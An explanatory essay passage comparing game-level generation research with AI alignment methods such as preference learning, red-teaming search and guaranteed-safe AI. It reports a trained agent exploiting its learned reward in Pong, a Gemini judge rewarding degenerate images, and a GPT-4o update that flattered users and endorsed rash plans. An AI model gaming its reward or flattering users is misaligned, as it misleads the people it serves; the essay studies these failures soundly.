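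A ranking avoids the problem of scale because it compares two of the same person's experiences. If researchers have only ratings, Yannakakis and Martínez advise converting each person's ratings into a separate ranking. They concede that people can misremember or deceive themselves whether they rate or rank.

Ratings still contain information that rankings leave out. Wang and Shah prove in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* that a suitable method using the ratings can beat every method that uses only their order, even when people's scales are distorted arbitrarily. The case for rankings is therefore mainly practical, because they are easier to give consistently and harder to misuse.

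### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder collected choices on a much larger scale and fitted no model to them. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2008) described a website where anyone could breed pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, clicked the ones they liked, and got 15 new images descended from those. A small network computed the colour of every point in each picture from its position. Breeding combined and altered these networks, which grew more complicated over the generations.

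People quickly tire of selecting pictures to breed, usually after 10 to 20 generations, which is rarely enough to produce anything recognisable. Picbreeder addressed this by letting users publish pictures that anyone else could continue breeding. One user started from somebody else's alien face, noticed that the eyes had slipped down and begun to look like wheels, and went on to breed cars. Secretan and colleagues (2011) reported that the average published picture was the result of about 151 generations, of which its publisher had contributed about 20. In three years the site gathered over 7,500 pictures.

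An earlier project, Living Image, had pooled everyone's votes instead. Each generation took 300 votes, and the project produced only 25 generations in 14 months. Secretan and colleagues also argue that people's preferences often conflict, so combining them tends to give a mediocre picture that satisfies nobody. On Picbreeder, two people who disagreed about a picture could each evolve their own version of it. A company that trains one chatbot on many people's judgements can't avoid the conflict so easily.

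Picbreeder needed a person for every choice, whereas the Mario model could make thousands of predictions after a few hundred answers. Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Adaptive game level creation through rank based interactive evolution*. Users ranked maps for a strategy game, a model adapted to their rankings, and an evolutionary search used the model to make new maps. They tested this only on artificial users, but the loop closely resembles the one OpenAI and DeepMind researchers made famous.

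### What the 2017 paper took and what it added

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied preference learning to programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program normally needs a reward, a number that tells it how well it is doing, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Their system learned the reward from people, through three processes that ran at the same time:

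1. The program acts in a game or a simulated robot body, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human choices, made in under an hour. On a set of standard robot tasks, training on 700 choices worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in one game the program never got past the first level. People judged less than 1 percent of what the programs did.

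The paper's related-work section lists four works on optimising with human preferences outside reinforcement learning. Two of them are Picbreeder and a 2016 study by Sørensen, Olsen and Risi in which people bred programs that play Super Mario. The paper does not cite Pedersen, Yannakakis or any of the work on Mario levels. It credits its basic approach to Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had taught simple agents from people's preferences. It credits its way of asking for comparisons to Aaron Wilson and colleagues.

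Picbreeder is therefore a limited case of *documented descent*, because Christiano and colleagues cite it as related work but do not say they took any part of their method from it. The Mario level studies are a *parallel*. Researchers in those studies collected pairwise choices, fitted a neural network to them and optimised against its predictions seven years before Christiano and colleagues, on a much smaller problem.

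Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution as making the method efficient enough to scale to large neural networks and much harder tasks. They also trained several copies of the reward model and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the copies' predictions differed most, although this sometimes made performance worse. Their evidence on comparisons partly supports Yannakakis and Martínez. People found it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them, and a model trained to predict comparisons did much better on the robot tasks than one trained to predict scores, though neither was consistently better on Atari.

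They also showed how such a system can go wrong. When they collected all the choices at the start, the program sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points or trying to win them, so the rallies went on forever. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the program learned to do that part very well. Asking for new choices throughout training largely prevented this, because people could choose against the strange behaviour once it appeared.

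### Why a preferred answer can still be harmful

New choices help only if the people making them dislike what has gone wrong. A preference model predicts which of two items somebody will pick. It doesn't measure harm, partly because its formula uses only the difference between the two items' scores. Scores of −50 and −51 give the first item the same 73 percent chance of being picked as scores of 2 and 1. No score marks the point below which an item is unacceptable, so the better of two terrible items still ranks first.

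Players in the Mario studies could say that neither level was fun, but Shaker and colleagues removed every pair without a clear preference before training. When the question was about fun, this removed 196 of 654 pairs. It was a sensible way to learn how players rank levels, but it also discarded the answers in which players had rejected both.

A model trained on people's choices also learns to predict only their answers to the question they were asked. The frustration model comes closest in this work to a model of harm, because it was trained on players' reports of which level was worse in a particular way. Pedersen and colleagues hoped to use it with the other models to make levels that were challenging but not frustrating. A developer could likewise ask people which of two answers is more harmful. This works only if they can recognise the harm, which often comes later, affects somebody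 else, or feels pleasant at the time.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that praised users extravagantly and endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. On 2 May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

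Replacing thumbs-up ratings with rankings would remove the differences in how people use a scale, but someone who enjoys being flattered can still prefer the flattering answer in a direct comparison. Yannakakis and Martínez's remark about self-deception comes close to this problem, although they meant it as a limit on measurement, not as a danger to the person answering.

The game literature contains few other warnings. Neither the 2009 Mario study nor the one by Shaker and colleagues discusses harm, and their levels could at worst annoy a player. The clearest warning came long after RLHF was in use. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reran Picbreeder with Google's Gemini 2.5 in place of the human users. In one run, the pictures that the AI rated highest were all soda-can lids seen from above, each with a perfect score of five. Another run filled part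 of its collection with dense patterns that people would struggle to interpret. Earle and colleagues, who include Togelius, comment that learned preferences "can be satisfied by textures as readily as by objects". This is the Pong problem again, in which a search finds output that the model rates highly but people do not like. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to catch because many of the people liked it too.

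## Judging a generator by everything it makes: the Launchpad level generator

A preference model scores items one at a time, so it can't detect a fault like the surplus of male blacksmiths, which is visible only across many items. In 2010 two game researchers proposed a simple way to examine a generator's output as a whole and tried it on a program that makes levels for games like *Super Mario World*.

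### From a rhythm to a level

Launchpad builds levels for platform games, in which the player runs and jumps across a series of ledges. Smith, Treanor and colleagues (2009) described the program, before it had a name, in *Rhythm-Based Level Generation for 2D Platformers*. They thought the key to such levels was the rhythm that players feel in their hands as they press the buttons.

Launchpad starts by generating a rhythm, which is a list of actions and times with no scenery. In one example, the player runs for four seconds, with a short jump halfway through, and then stands still for two. The player then runs for another four seconds, with a short jump at the start and a long one halfway through.

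A grammar then replaces each action with something that makes the player perform it. A jump might become a gap, an enemy or a spring, and a pause might become a moving platform the player has to wait for. The same rhythm can therefore produce levels that look very different but feel much the same to play.

The generator uses a model of how the character moves to rule out anything the character can't do. Suppose a jump across a flat gap takes half a second and a jump onto a spring takes a second and a half. If the next jump must start one second after this one, the generator can use the gap but not the spring. This is inner regulation, and it means a player can finish every level.

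The program joins these pieces, each 5 to 20 seconds long, with small platforms where the player can rest. The grammar controls the details of each piece but not the level as a whole, so a level may go off course or contain far too many springs. Smith and colleagues found that tightening the grammar to exclude bad levels generally excluded some good ones too, the same drawback as deleting "sleepy" from a list of moods. They instead added outer regulation, in which the program generates many levels, scores each on how closely it follows a path the designer has drawn and how well its mix of obstacles matches the designer's settings, and keeps the best one.

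### Ten thousand levels on a chart

Researchers usually presented a level generator by showing a few of its levels and perhaps mentioning how fast it ran. Smith and Whitehead (2010), in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, objected that a program that makes tens of thousands of levels in minutes is useless if many of them are effectively identical. They wanted to know its expressive range, the style and variety of everything it could make. Their method has four steps:

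1. Choose some measurements that apply to any finished level.
2. Generate a large sample and measure every level in it.
3. Plot the sample on a grid, with one measurement along each axis, and colour each cell by how many levels fall into it.
4. Change one of the generator's settings, repeat, and compare the charts.

They measured linearity and leniency. For linearity, the program fits a straight line through the centres of a level's platforms, averages their distances from it, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the platforms lie along a straight line, which can slope.

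Leniency is how forgiving a level is, but a higher score means a less lenient level. A gap, an enemy or a fall counts as 1, a spring or a crushing obstacle as 0.5, a moving platform as −0.5, and a jump with no gap under it as −1. Scores for whole levels run from −1 to 1, so they are presumably averages. If so, a level with one gap, one enemy, one spring and one jump with no gap under it would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 − 1) / 4 = 0.375. The linearity scale is also reversed, so a higher score means a less linear level.

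The two measurements were deliberately chosen from outside Launchpad's settings. *Evaluating content generators*, a textbook chapter by Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, advises choosing measurements as far from the settings as possible. If a generator has a difficulty setting, measuring difficulty can only confirm that the setting works.

Smith and Whitehead generated 10,000 levels with every type of obstacle equally likely. The levels bunched towards the linear end of the chart and slightly towards the harsh end. The harshness was probably due to the scoring, since more kinds of obstacle have positive scores than negative ones.

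The linearity came from a small change Smith and Whitehead made late in development. Early levels had no visible patterns, whereas Mario levels tend to repeat a shape a few times. They therefore made the program slightly more likely to reuse an obstacle it had just used. But when the obstacle was a jump up to a higher platform, the program tended to keep adding more of them, which made a straight staircase. They wrote that without the chart they would never have realised how far-reaching the effects of this change were.

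Comparing charts for different settings also showed that dense or long rhythms made levels straighter, because they contained more actions, which gave the program more chances to repeat itself. Evenly spaced rhythms produced the most variety. Uneven ones often left too little time for a spring or a long fall.

Straight levels are harmless, but this is the same kind of fault as the male blacksmiths, because no single level was wrong and the cause was a rule somebody had added for a sensible reason. The fault showed up on the chart because linearity happened to be one of the axes. A designer who never thinks to count male and female blacksmiths won't find that bias by charting other things.

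### Typical, good and fit to show

Computational creativity researchers also had ways of judging output in bulk. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, starts with people rating each output from 0 to 1 for typicality and for quality. Typicality is how far the output is an example of the intended kind of thing, such as a poem, and quality is how good an example it is. Ritchie separated the two because programs of the time often failed at the more basic task of producing the intended kind of thing. For example, their poems were not always recognisable as poems.

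Ritchie derives 18 criteria from these ratings. Most are averages or proportions, such as the share of outputs that are typical and the share of untypical outputs that are good. The second share matters because people consider work more creative when it succeeds despite breaking the norms of its genre. Other criteria measure how much of the output reproduces the examples that guided the program's design.

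Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to WASP, his program for writing Spanish verse in the form of a sixteenth-century sonnet. Volunteers rated 168 of its stanzas for typicality and quality. With a pass mark of 0.7 for both ratings, 54 percent were typical, 24 percent were good, and only 5 percent were both good and untypical. These figures depend heavily on the pass mark. The share of good stanzas rises to 50 percent with a pass mark of 0.5 and to 68 percent with a pass mark of 0.3.

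None of the 18 criteria concerns offensive output, but a third rating for it would be easy to add. Ritchie complains that people treated the criteria as a fixed checklist, when they were a collection to select from and add to.

Colton and Wiggins (2012) pointed out in *Computational Creativity* that in many projects, the programmer looks through the program's output and shows other people only the best of it. They called the share that is fit to show the curation coefficient. They gave no formula, but in their example a programmer finds one of the program's poems in a thousand good enough, which would make the coefficient 0.001. An anthology of those poems might look impressive, but the person who chose them did much of the creative work.

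If the author lets the program pick its own best poems, the published poems will probably get worse, even though the program is doing more. Colton and Wiggins compare this to latent heat, the heat that melts ice without making it warmer.

A poet can throw away 999 poems, but a game or a Twitter bot usually delivers whatever it generates, so somebody has to choose in advance. Cross (2017), in *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)*, reports a talk in which Kate Compton, the creator of Tracery, described doing this for the game *Spore*. She looked at as many generated planets as she could, listed the seed numbers that produced good ones, and dropped the rest. She said this was quicker than writing a proper algorithm. Compton could accept or reject individual planets, whereas Braben and Bell had discarded a whole galaxy of *Elite* to get rid of one planet.

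### What players thought of the levels

Linearity and leniency became standard measurements, and many researchers used only these two to evaluate a new generator. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015) compared them with players' ratings. Thirty-seven people each played one level from each of four generators, 148 levels in total. After each level, they rated how enjoyable, attractive and difficult it was.

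None of the four measurements tested tracked how much players enjoyed a level. Leniency was supposed to approximate difficulty, but its correlation with players' difficulty ratings was only 0.199, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Linearity correlated similarly weakly with how attractive players found a level.

Two of the generators scored almost the same on every measure. Both assembled levels from short pieces whose difficulty people had rated, but one arranged the pieces so that difficulty rose to a peak and then fell, while the other let it vary at random. Players enjoyed the first arrangement significantly more. The leniency score did not reflect this difference because it adds up a level's hazards regardless of their order. It can also be misleading when a level is full of enemies but has an easy path around them.

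The study was small, and it probably made leniency look like a worse measurement than it is, because Mariño and colleagues had adjusted the generators to produce levels of similar difficulty. That left less difference to measure. They also point out that these measurements were not designed to capture enjoyment.

Mariño and colleagues still recommend the measurements for a quick first look, and especially for judging variety, because a player would have to play many levels from one generator to judge how varied they are. Their results are therefore evidence against using a chart to show that levels are good, but much weaker evidence against using it as Smith and Whitehead did, to find out what a generator tends to make. An automatic score for offensiveness would need the same check against people's judgements before anyone relied on a chart of it.

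### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

A chart may also show variety that nobody notices. Compton called this the "ten thousand bowls of oatmeal problem". Every bowl has its oats in slightly different places, but to the person eating, they are all just oatmeal. According to Cross, Compton argued that a small number of distinct things is worth more than an enormous number that players can't tell apart. As a test, she suggested asking whether anyone would write fan fiction about the thing.

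In *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (2023), Rabii and Cook (ANGELINA's author) use Kolmogorov complexity to try to explain why designers keep ending up with oatmeal. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, together with its input, that produces it. A thousand zeros have low complexity because a two-line program can print them, while the first thousand prime numbers need a longer program.

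Let L be the length of a generator's code in bits, N the number of different things it can make, and K the complexity of the most complex of them. For an idealised generator, in which all inputs have the same length and each gives a different output, Rabii and Cook prove that

L + log₂ N ≥ K ≥ log₂ N

The upper limit holds because the generator's code plus the right input is enough to reproduce any output, and an input that picks out one of N outputs takes log₂ N bits. The lower limit holds because there are too few short descriptions to give each of N different outputs its own.

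Suppose the code is 10,000 bits long and the generator can make 2²⁰ things, or about a million. Then nothing it makes can have a complexity above 10,020 bits. A designer can raise that limit by 10 bits by adding 10 bits of code, which is about one character of text, or by keeping the code the same length and multiplying the number of outputs by 2¹⁰, from about a million to about a billion.

Rabii and Cook call oatmeal cheap because combining existing parts at random takes hardly any effort and produces huge numbers of things with no new knowledge to shape them. Writing code is slow because the designer has to put some knowledge into it, such as what a village looks like.

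The theorem doesn't quite prove this. It limits only how complex the most complex output can be, and complexity is not the same as interest. A screen of random static is extremely complex but soon becomes dull. Concluding from the formula that people will get bored also requires a judgement about what they notice, though a plausible one.

One of their own examples suggests that reducing what a generator can make can improve it. The designer of the game *Tea Garden* cut its generated flowers from 12 pixels square to 6, which made them simpler and fewer, and preferred the result. Boris the Brave's *oatmeal spice* (2026) likewise recommends removing things from a dull generator to make it more interesting.

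When a generator's outputs are nearly identical, the harmful ones are probably also harder to catch. Somebody who reads thousands of similar descriptions will start to skim, and may miss the one with a bad word in it.

### One bad output in ten thousand

Even a reader who never skims will miss problems that are rare enough. Suppose each output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being offensive. The chance that 1,000 outputs are all harmless is then 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.90, so a check of that many will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten.

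| Outputs checked | Chance of finding nothing offensive |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

If the generator makes a billion outputs, about 100,000 will be offensive. A billion is a realistic number, since the advertising for *Borderlands 3* promised more than a billion guns.

A generator can produce many offensive outputs even if a large sample contains none. If someone reads 10,000 outputs and finds nothing offensive, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of that size would have about a 5 percent chance of being clean, and a billion outputs would include about 300,000 offensive ones.

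The methods in this section are poor at finding such cases. Shaker and colleagues suggest enlarging a sample until the charts stop changing. This is a sensible way to see what a generator usually does, but the charts will stop changing long before the rare outputs appear, and one of those outputs would add only one level to one cell. Ritchie's averages have the same weakness. If one output in 10,000 falls from a perfect score of 1 to 0, the average falls by 0.0001.

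The calculation also assumes that outputs come up at random. People who can steer a generator, as players could in *AI Dungeon*, can make a rare output common by asking for it.

### Filling every cell

Searching for unusual outputs is quicker than sampling until they appear. Quality diversity algorithms search for them by looking for a large set of good solutions that differ from one another, whereas an ordinary search looks for one best solution.

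Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published the best-known of them, MAP-Elites, in 2015. It uses a grid much like Smith and Whitehead's, except that each cell holds the best example found so far instead of a count. For platform levels, it would work like this:

1. Generate some random levels, measure their linearity and leniency, and put each in the cell where it belongs.
2. Pick a level from the grid at random and make a slightly altered copy.
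3. Measure the copy and score its quality.
4. Put it in its own cell if that cell is empty or if it beats the level already there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat many thousands of times.

A level competes only with others in the same cell, so a mediocre but very unusual level survives because its cell contains no other levels. Altered copies of it may then land in cells that random generation would almost never reach.

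An empty cell may still be impossible to fill, or the search may not have reached it yet. Bazzaz and Cooper (2025), in *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, addressed this by going through the grid with a constraint solver. They cut the levels of *Super Mario Bros.* into 2,302 overlapping segments and plotted them by how many solid tiles and how many hazards each contained. Then they picked cells with fewer than ten segments and, for each, tried to generate a new segment with exactly that cell's counts using the solver.

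With the loosest rules about which tiles may go together, the solver succeeded in 313 of 315 attempts and reported the other two as impossible. The strictest rules produced levels that looked more like the original game, but the solver ran out of time in 21 of 200 attempts. When the solver finishes, the method can therefore distinguish what a generator rarely makes from what it can't make. It works only for properties that someone can state as a count of tiles, so it can't test for offensiveness.

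*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) used quality diversity search to find varied failures in language models.

### Sameness in language models

Language models also have an oatmeal problem. Liwei Jiang and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) by repeatedly giving many models the same open-ended requests and comparing the answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. Models from different companies gave similar answers, so switching from one model to another would not have added much variety.

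For *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models for unusual uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten versions of the request 100 times per model, which gave 12,000 answers. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model from Google, repeated specific phrases in 64 percent of its outputs. For OpenAI's GPT 5.1, 99.5 percent of the ideas were unique.

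Compton's objection applies to the second figure, because Haase and colleagues counted two ideas as different if their wording differed at all, apart from capital letters, spacing and final punctuation. A planter for basil and a planter for mint would both count as unique, even though the ideas are nearly the same.

Haase and colleagues' main finding was that the same model gives varying answers to the same request. This variation accounted for about 11 percent of the total variation in originality and 34 percent of that in the number of ideas. They warn that researchers who run each request once may mistake this chance variation for a real difference between models or prompts. Smith and Whitehead had made a similar complaint about judging generators by a few examples.

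### Shared ideas and separate sources

Haase and colleagues place their work among studies of prompting and of experimental method in psychology, and their creativity test also comes from psychologists. Their review of earlier research doesn't cover game generators. No citation of Smith and Whitehead has turned up in *Artificial Hivemind* either. Expressive range analysis is therefore a parallel to these papers rather than an influence on them. Drawing a large sample before judging a random process is ordinary statistics, so neither field needed to learn it from the other.

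The curation coefficient is also a *parallel*. AI developers often report what share of a model's answers break their rules, which is much the same measure except that answers are rejected only for harm. This practice has no known link to Colton and Wiggins.

Quality diversity is a case of *documented descent*, because *Rainbow Teaming* credits MAP-Elites. But Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on robots and neural networks, and game researchers borrowed it as alignment researchers did. Its clearest connection to earlier creative systems is Picbreeder. Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's makers, has described how watching people breed pictures led him and Joel Lehman to novelty search, which rewards a program for finding something new instead of something better. Mouret and Clune built on novelty search.

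## Levels that cannot break a stated rule: the puzzle game Refraction

A constraint solver can guarantee that no level it generates is broken, as long as the designer can state exactly what counts as broken. Sampling levels can't guarantee this, because the next one may still be broken. Researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, Santa Cruz relied on the solver's guarantee for *Refraction*, an online puzzle game that teaches fractions. Levels in that game are often bad because players can finish them without doing the arithmetic.

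### Guess, deduce, forbid

The researchers used a form of constraint solving called answer set programming. Smith, Andersen and colleagues (2012) explain in *A Case Study of Expressively Constrainable Level Design Automation Tools* that the designer describes a valid level with three kinds of rule. Choice rules define what the solver may guess, deductive rules define what follows from a guess, and integrity constraints forbid guesses with certain consequences.

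Suppose a level has six squares. The player starts at A and has to reach F, moving up, down or sideways.

```
A B C
D E F
```

A and F are always floor. Three rules describe the rest:

1. Choice: B, C, D and E can each be floor or wall.
2. Deduction: the player can reach A, and can reach any floor square next to a square they can reach.
3. Constraint: forbid any layout in which the player can't reach F.

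The first rule allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 layouts, and the third rules out eight of them. Here is one of the eight, with dots for floor and # for walls:

```
A . #
. # F
```

The player can get to B and D but no further.

A solver can find this out without building all 16 layouts. Once it has placed walls at B and D, the player is stuck at A whatever the other squares contain, so the solver can reject all four layouts with those walls without checking each one. It can also record the combination as a new constraint to avoid trying it again. This hardly matters with six squares, but a 10 by 10 grid where each square can be floor or wall has about 10³⁰ layouts.

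### Lasers and fractions

In *Refraction*, the player places pieces on a 10-by-10 grid to carry laser beams to animals stranded in spaceships. Each ship needs a particular amount of power. Benders turn a beam, splitters divide it into two or three equal parts, and combiners add beams whose fractions have the same denominator. Expanders multiply a fraction's numerator and denominator by the same number. To make 3/4 from a beam of power 1, for example, a player can split it into halves, split one half into quarters, expand the other half to 2/4, and combine it with one of the quarters.

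Smith, Andersen and colleagues built three level-design tools twice, first with their own algorithms and then with answer set programming. The new versions took about 450 lines of code instead of about 3,100. The table gives average times over 1,000 runs on one complicated puzzle. Preparation is the time the solver takes to translate the rules before searching.

| Task | Hand-written algorithm | Answer set search | Answer set preparation |
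|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the pieces and fractions | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | 530 ms |
| Place them on the grid | 650 ms | 110 ms | 630 ms |
| Solve a finished puzzle | nothing found in an hour | 350 ms | 340 ms |

Including preparation time, the solver was slower than the hand-written program at the first task and slightly slower at the second. However, it could solve finished puzzles, which the hand-written program could not do for this example.

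The solver also produced levels that obeyed every rule but looked terrible. With one fast setting, it often clustered all the pieces near a corner of the grid. Smith, Andersen and colleagues first tried making the search more random, which didn't reliably help. They then required each level's intended solution to have a beam in each of the north, south, east and west halves of the board. This fixed the problem, but they only knew they needed the rule after seeing the ugly levels.

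### Why one good solution is not enough

The first tools could guarantee that a puzzle had a solution that used the right piece of mathematics, but not that players would use that solution.

Smith, Butler and Popović (2013), in *Quantifying over Play*, describe a level that a designer on their team made with a learning scientist, meant to make players work out 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/12. Some students add numerators and denominators separately, so they think 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12. To catch this mistake, the designer added two beams of 1/6 that the correct solution would leave unused. But 1/6 equals 2/12, and the team noticed only much later that a player could connect one of those beams to the ship and finish without adding anything.

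They called this a shortcut, meaning any solution that the designer doesn't want. For the sequel, *Refraction 2*, they asked the solver for puzzles with no shortcuts. Let p be a puzzle, s the intended solution, and t any arrangement of pieces that a player might try. The solver has to find a p and an s such that, for every t,

Solves(s, p) and [if Solves(t, p) then Concept(t, p)]

Here Concept(t, p) means that the arrangement uses whatever the level is meant to teach. In the faulty level, connecting a single beam of 1/6 solves the puzzle but uses no addition, so the condition fails and the solver rejects the puzzle. Without the first half of the condition, an impossible puzzle would pass, because it has no shortcuts either.

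Showing that a puzzle has no shortcut is much harder than showing that it has a solution, because it means ruling out every arrangement instead of finding one that works. Smith, Butler and Popović rejected the obvious approach of having one program propose puzzles and a second check them for shortcuts, because the first program would keep proposing variations on an idea that always failed for the same reason. The solver they used also contains a generator and a tester, but every shortcut the tester finds becomes a new constraint on the generator.

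They tried it with four requirements on a 2011 laptop:

| What every solution must include | Time to find a puzzle |
|---|---|
| At least one splitter and one combiner | 7.26 seconds |
| At least two of each | 18.9 seconds |
| One network of beams joining every piece | 152 seconds |
| One network joining every piece, on a board with no obstacles | 74.2 seconds |

Each time in the table is for a single puzzle, so the table shows that the method can work but not how long it usually takes. The last result is impressive because human designers often add obstacles so that there are few enough solutions to check by hand. The solver could leave the board open and still guarantee that the puzzle had no easy solution.

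The guarantee covers what players build but not what they learn. A player forced to use a splitter may still place it correctly by luck. Smith, Butler and Popović observe that on a board with many obstacles, players who are only trying to route a beam around them may solve the mathematics by accident. They also say that what makes a puzzle difficult, interesting or elegant "is not easy to state".

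### Editing with a solver, and repairing broken levels

Tanagra, a level editor for platform games, leaves those judgements to a person. Gillian Smith's *Expressive Design Tools* (2012) describes how the designer and the program edit the same level. The designer can place platforms, change the level's rhythm along a timeline, and ask the program to fill in the rest. The program chooses patterns such as a gap, an enemy or a staircase, each with its own constraints. In a staircase, for example, all the gaps must have the same width and height. A numerical solver then looks for positions that satisfy all the constraints, including the requirement that the player can reach every platform. It returns either a level or a message that none exists.

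The designer doesn't have to write a rule for "dull" or "ugly", because they can see the level and fix it. But this works only if a person reviews the levels, so it wouldn't help a game that makes new ones during play.

Sorenson and Pasquier (2010), in *Towards a Generic Framework for Automated Video Game Level Creation*, wanted a program to judge fun by itself. They thought fun was too complicated to express as the simple true-or-false conditions that most solvers require. An evolutionary search can use a score instead, but it handles strict rules poorly because a small change to a good level often breaks it.

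The researchers therefore kept two populations of up to 50 levels each. One contained only levels that met every constraint, and the program bred these to be more fun. The other contained the broken levels, which the program bred to break fewer constraints. For instance, a level got a penalty point for each place where a player could get stuck. A broken level moved to the first population once its penalties reached zero, and a valid level moved to the second if breeding broke it. Keeping the broken levels preserved useful variety that an ordinary search would have thrown away.

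The fun score was based on the idea that difficulty adds to fun until the player has had too much of it, then subtracts from fun until the player has had a rest. The search therefore favoured levels that alternate between hard and easy stretches. Two levels in the style of *Super Mario Bros.* took 892 and 3,119 generations, and each level took under half an hour on a laptop. With new building blocks and constraints, the same method made maps for an adventure game like *The Legend of Zelda* in under an hour each.

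A level in the valid population has passed every check, so in that respect it is as safe as one from a solver. But the search may never find a valid level, and it can't prove that none exists. Smith, Andersen and colleagues preferred a solver for *Refraction* for this reason, because they needed strict rules more than a fun score. Both methods still require someone to write down the constraints.

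### Conditions that nobody can write

A *Refraction* level whose asteroids happened to form a swastika would satisfy every rule described so far, and a solver could return it like any other valid level. A designer who thought of this could forbid the pattern, then its mirror image, larger versions, and versions with a square missing. Each constraint would always block the patterns it described, but no others.

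A swastika has a shape that a rule can describe, but nobody has a formal condition for "is not demeaning". Whether a joke about a sleepy nation demeans anyone depends on who tells it, who hears it, and what people have said about that nation before, none of which is in the sentence itself. A designer can forbid particular words or pairs of words, as word filters do, but the solver will then guarantee only that those words or pairs are absent.

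Conditions become hard to write long before that point. Bazzaz and Cooper note that even linearity is harder to define for their solver than a tile count.

A designer could instead train a classifier to recognise demeaning text and require the solver's output to pass it. This would turn a vague idea into a formal condition, but it would guarantee only that the output passed the classifier. Solvers are also good at finding unusual ways to meet a condition, so this one might well produce insults that the classifier had not learned to recognise.

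### Guaranteed formats for language models

Constrained decoding gives a similar guarantee about a language model's output. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model normally uses those probabilities to pick one. With constrained decoding, the program first removes every token that would break a required format. If a shop wants reviews scored from 1 to 5, it can remove everything except those five digits, so the model can't answer "excellent" or 6.

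The model can still give a 5 to a kettle that caught fire. If the format includes a comment field, the model can fill it with abuse and the output will still be valid. Developers use constrained decoding mainly because other software has to read the output, and it works very well for that. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered it, and in 2026 it is a routine part of building software on language models.

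### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, to guarantee what AI systems do in the world. A system's output would pass through three components before it has any effect. A world model describes what the output would do, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the output meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

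The *Refraction* generator has small versions of all three parts. Its world model is the rules of the game, its specification is that every solution uses the concept, and its verifier is the tester. But its world model is exact, because the game's makers wrote those rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can miss serious failures. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They accept that specifications are hard to write, and use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler specification might match people's judgements in normal cases but fail once a capable system started optimising for it. They suggest beginning with narrower guarantees, such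 as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

Critics doubt that the approach will go much further. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson is extremely sceptical that proofs will give strong protection against major AI threats in the near term.

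Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends the proposal, which Ammann co-authored. Ammann argues that a world model can be useful without being exact if it errs on the side of caution. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof can rely on that prediction if it is true. One commenter asked what a cautious model of human psychology would look like, or how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Another called the agenda "vaporware", and a third thought this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

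The question about psychology is the hardest one for the proposal, and it applies equally to demeaning text. In another comment, Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, explained that a board of experts, not the DNA synthesiser, would list the safe sequences, and the proof would ensure that the machine made only those. People would still make the difficult judgement, just as they decided what counted as a shortcut in *Refraction*. This approach is sensible for a synthesiser, but nobody can list every acceptable sentence in advance.

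The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the idea through a programme that Dalrymple led. The programme originally planned to fund a general-purpose system for using frontier AI under such guarantees, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as cancelled. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme would instead build a broader set of mathematical tools for tasks such as checking software and hardware. In 2026, under new leadership, ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can often say precisely what a program or chip must never do. AI systems have become very good at writing computer-checked proofs, which makes the verifier much more practical but doesn't settle what it should verify.

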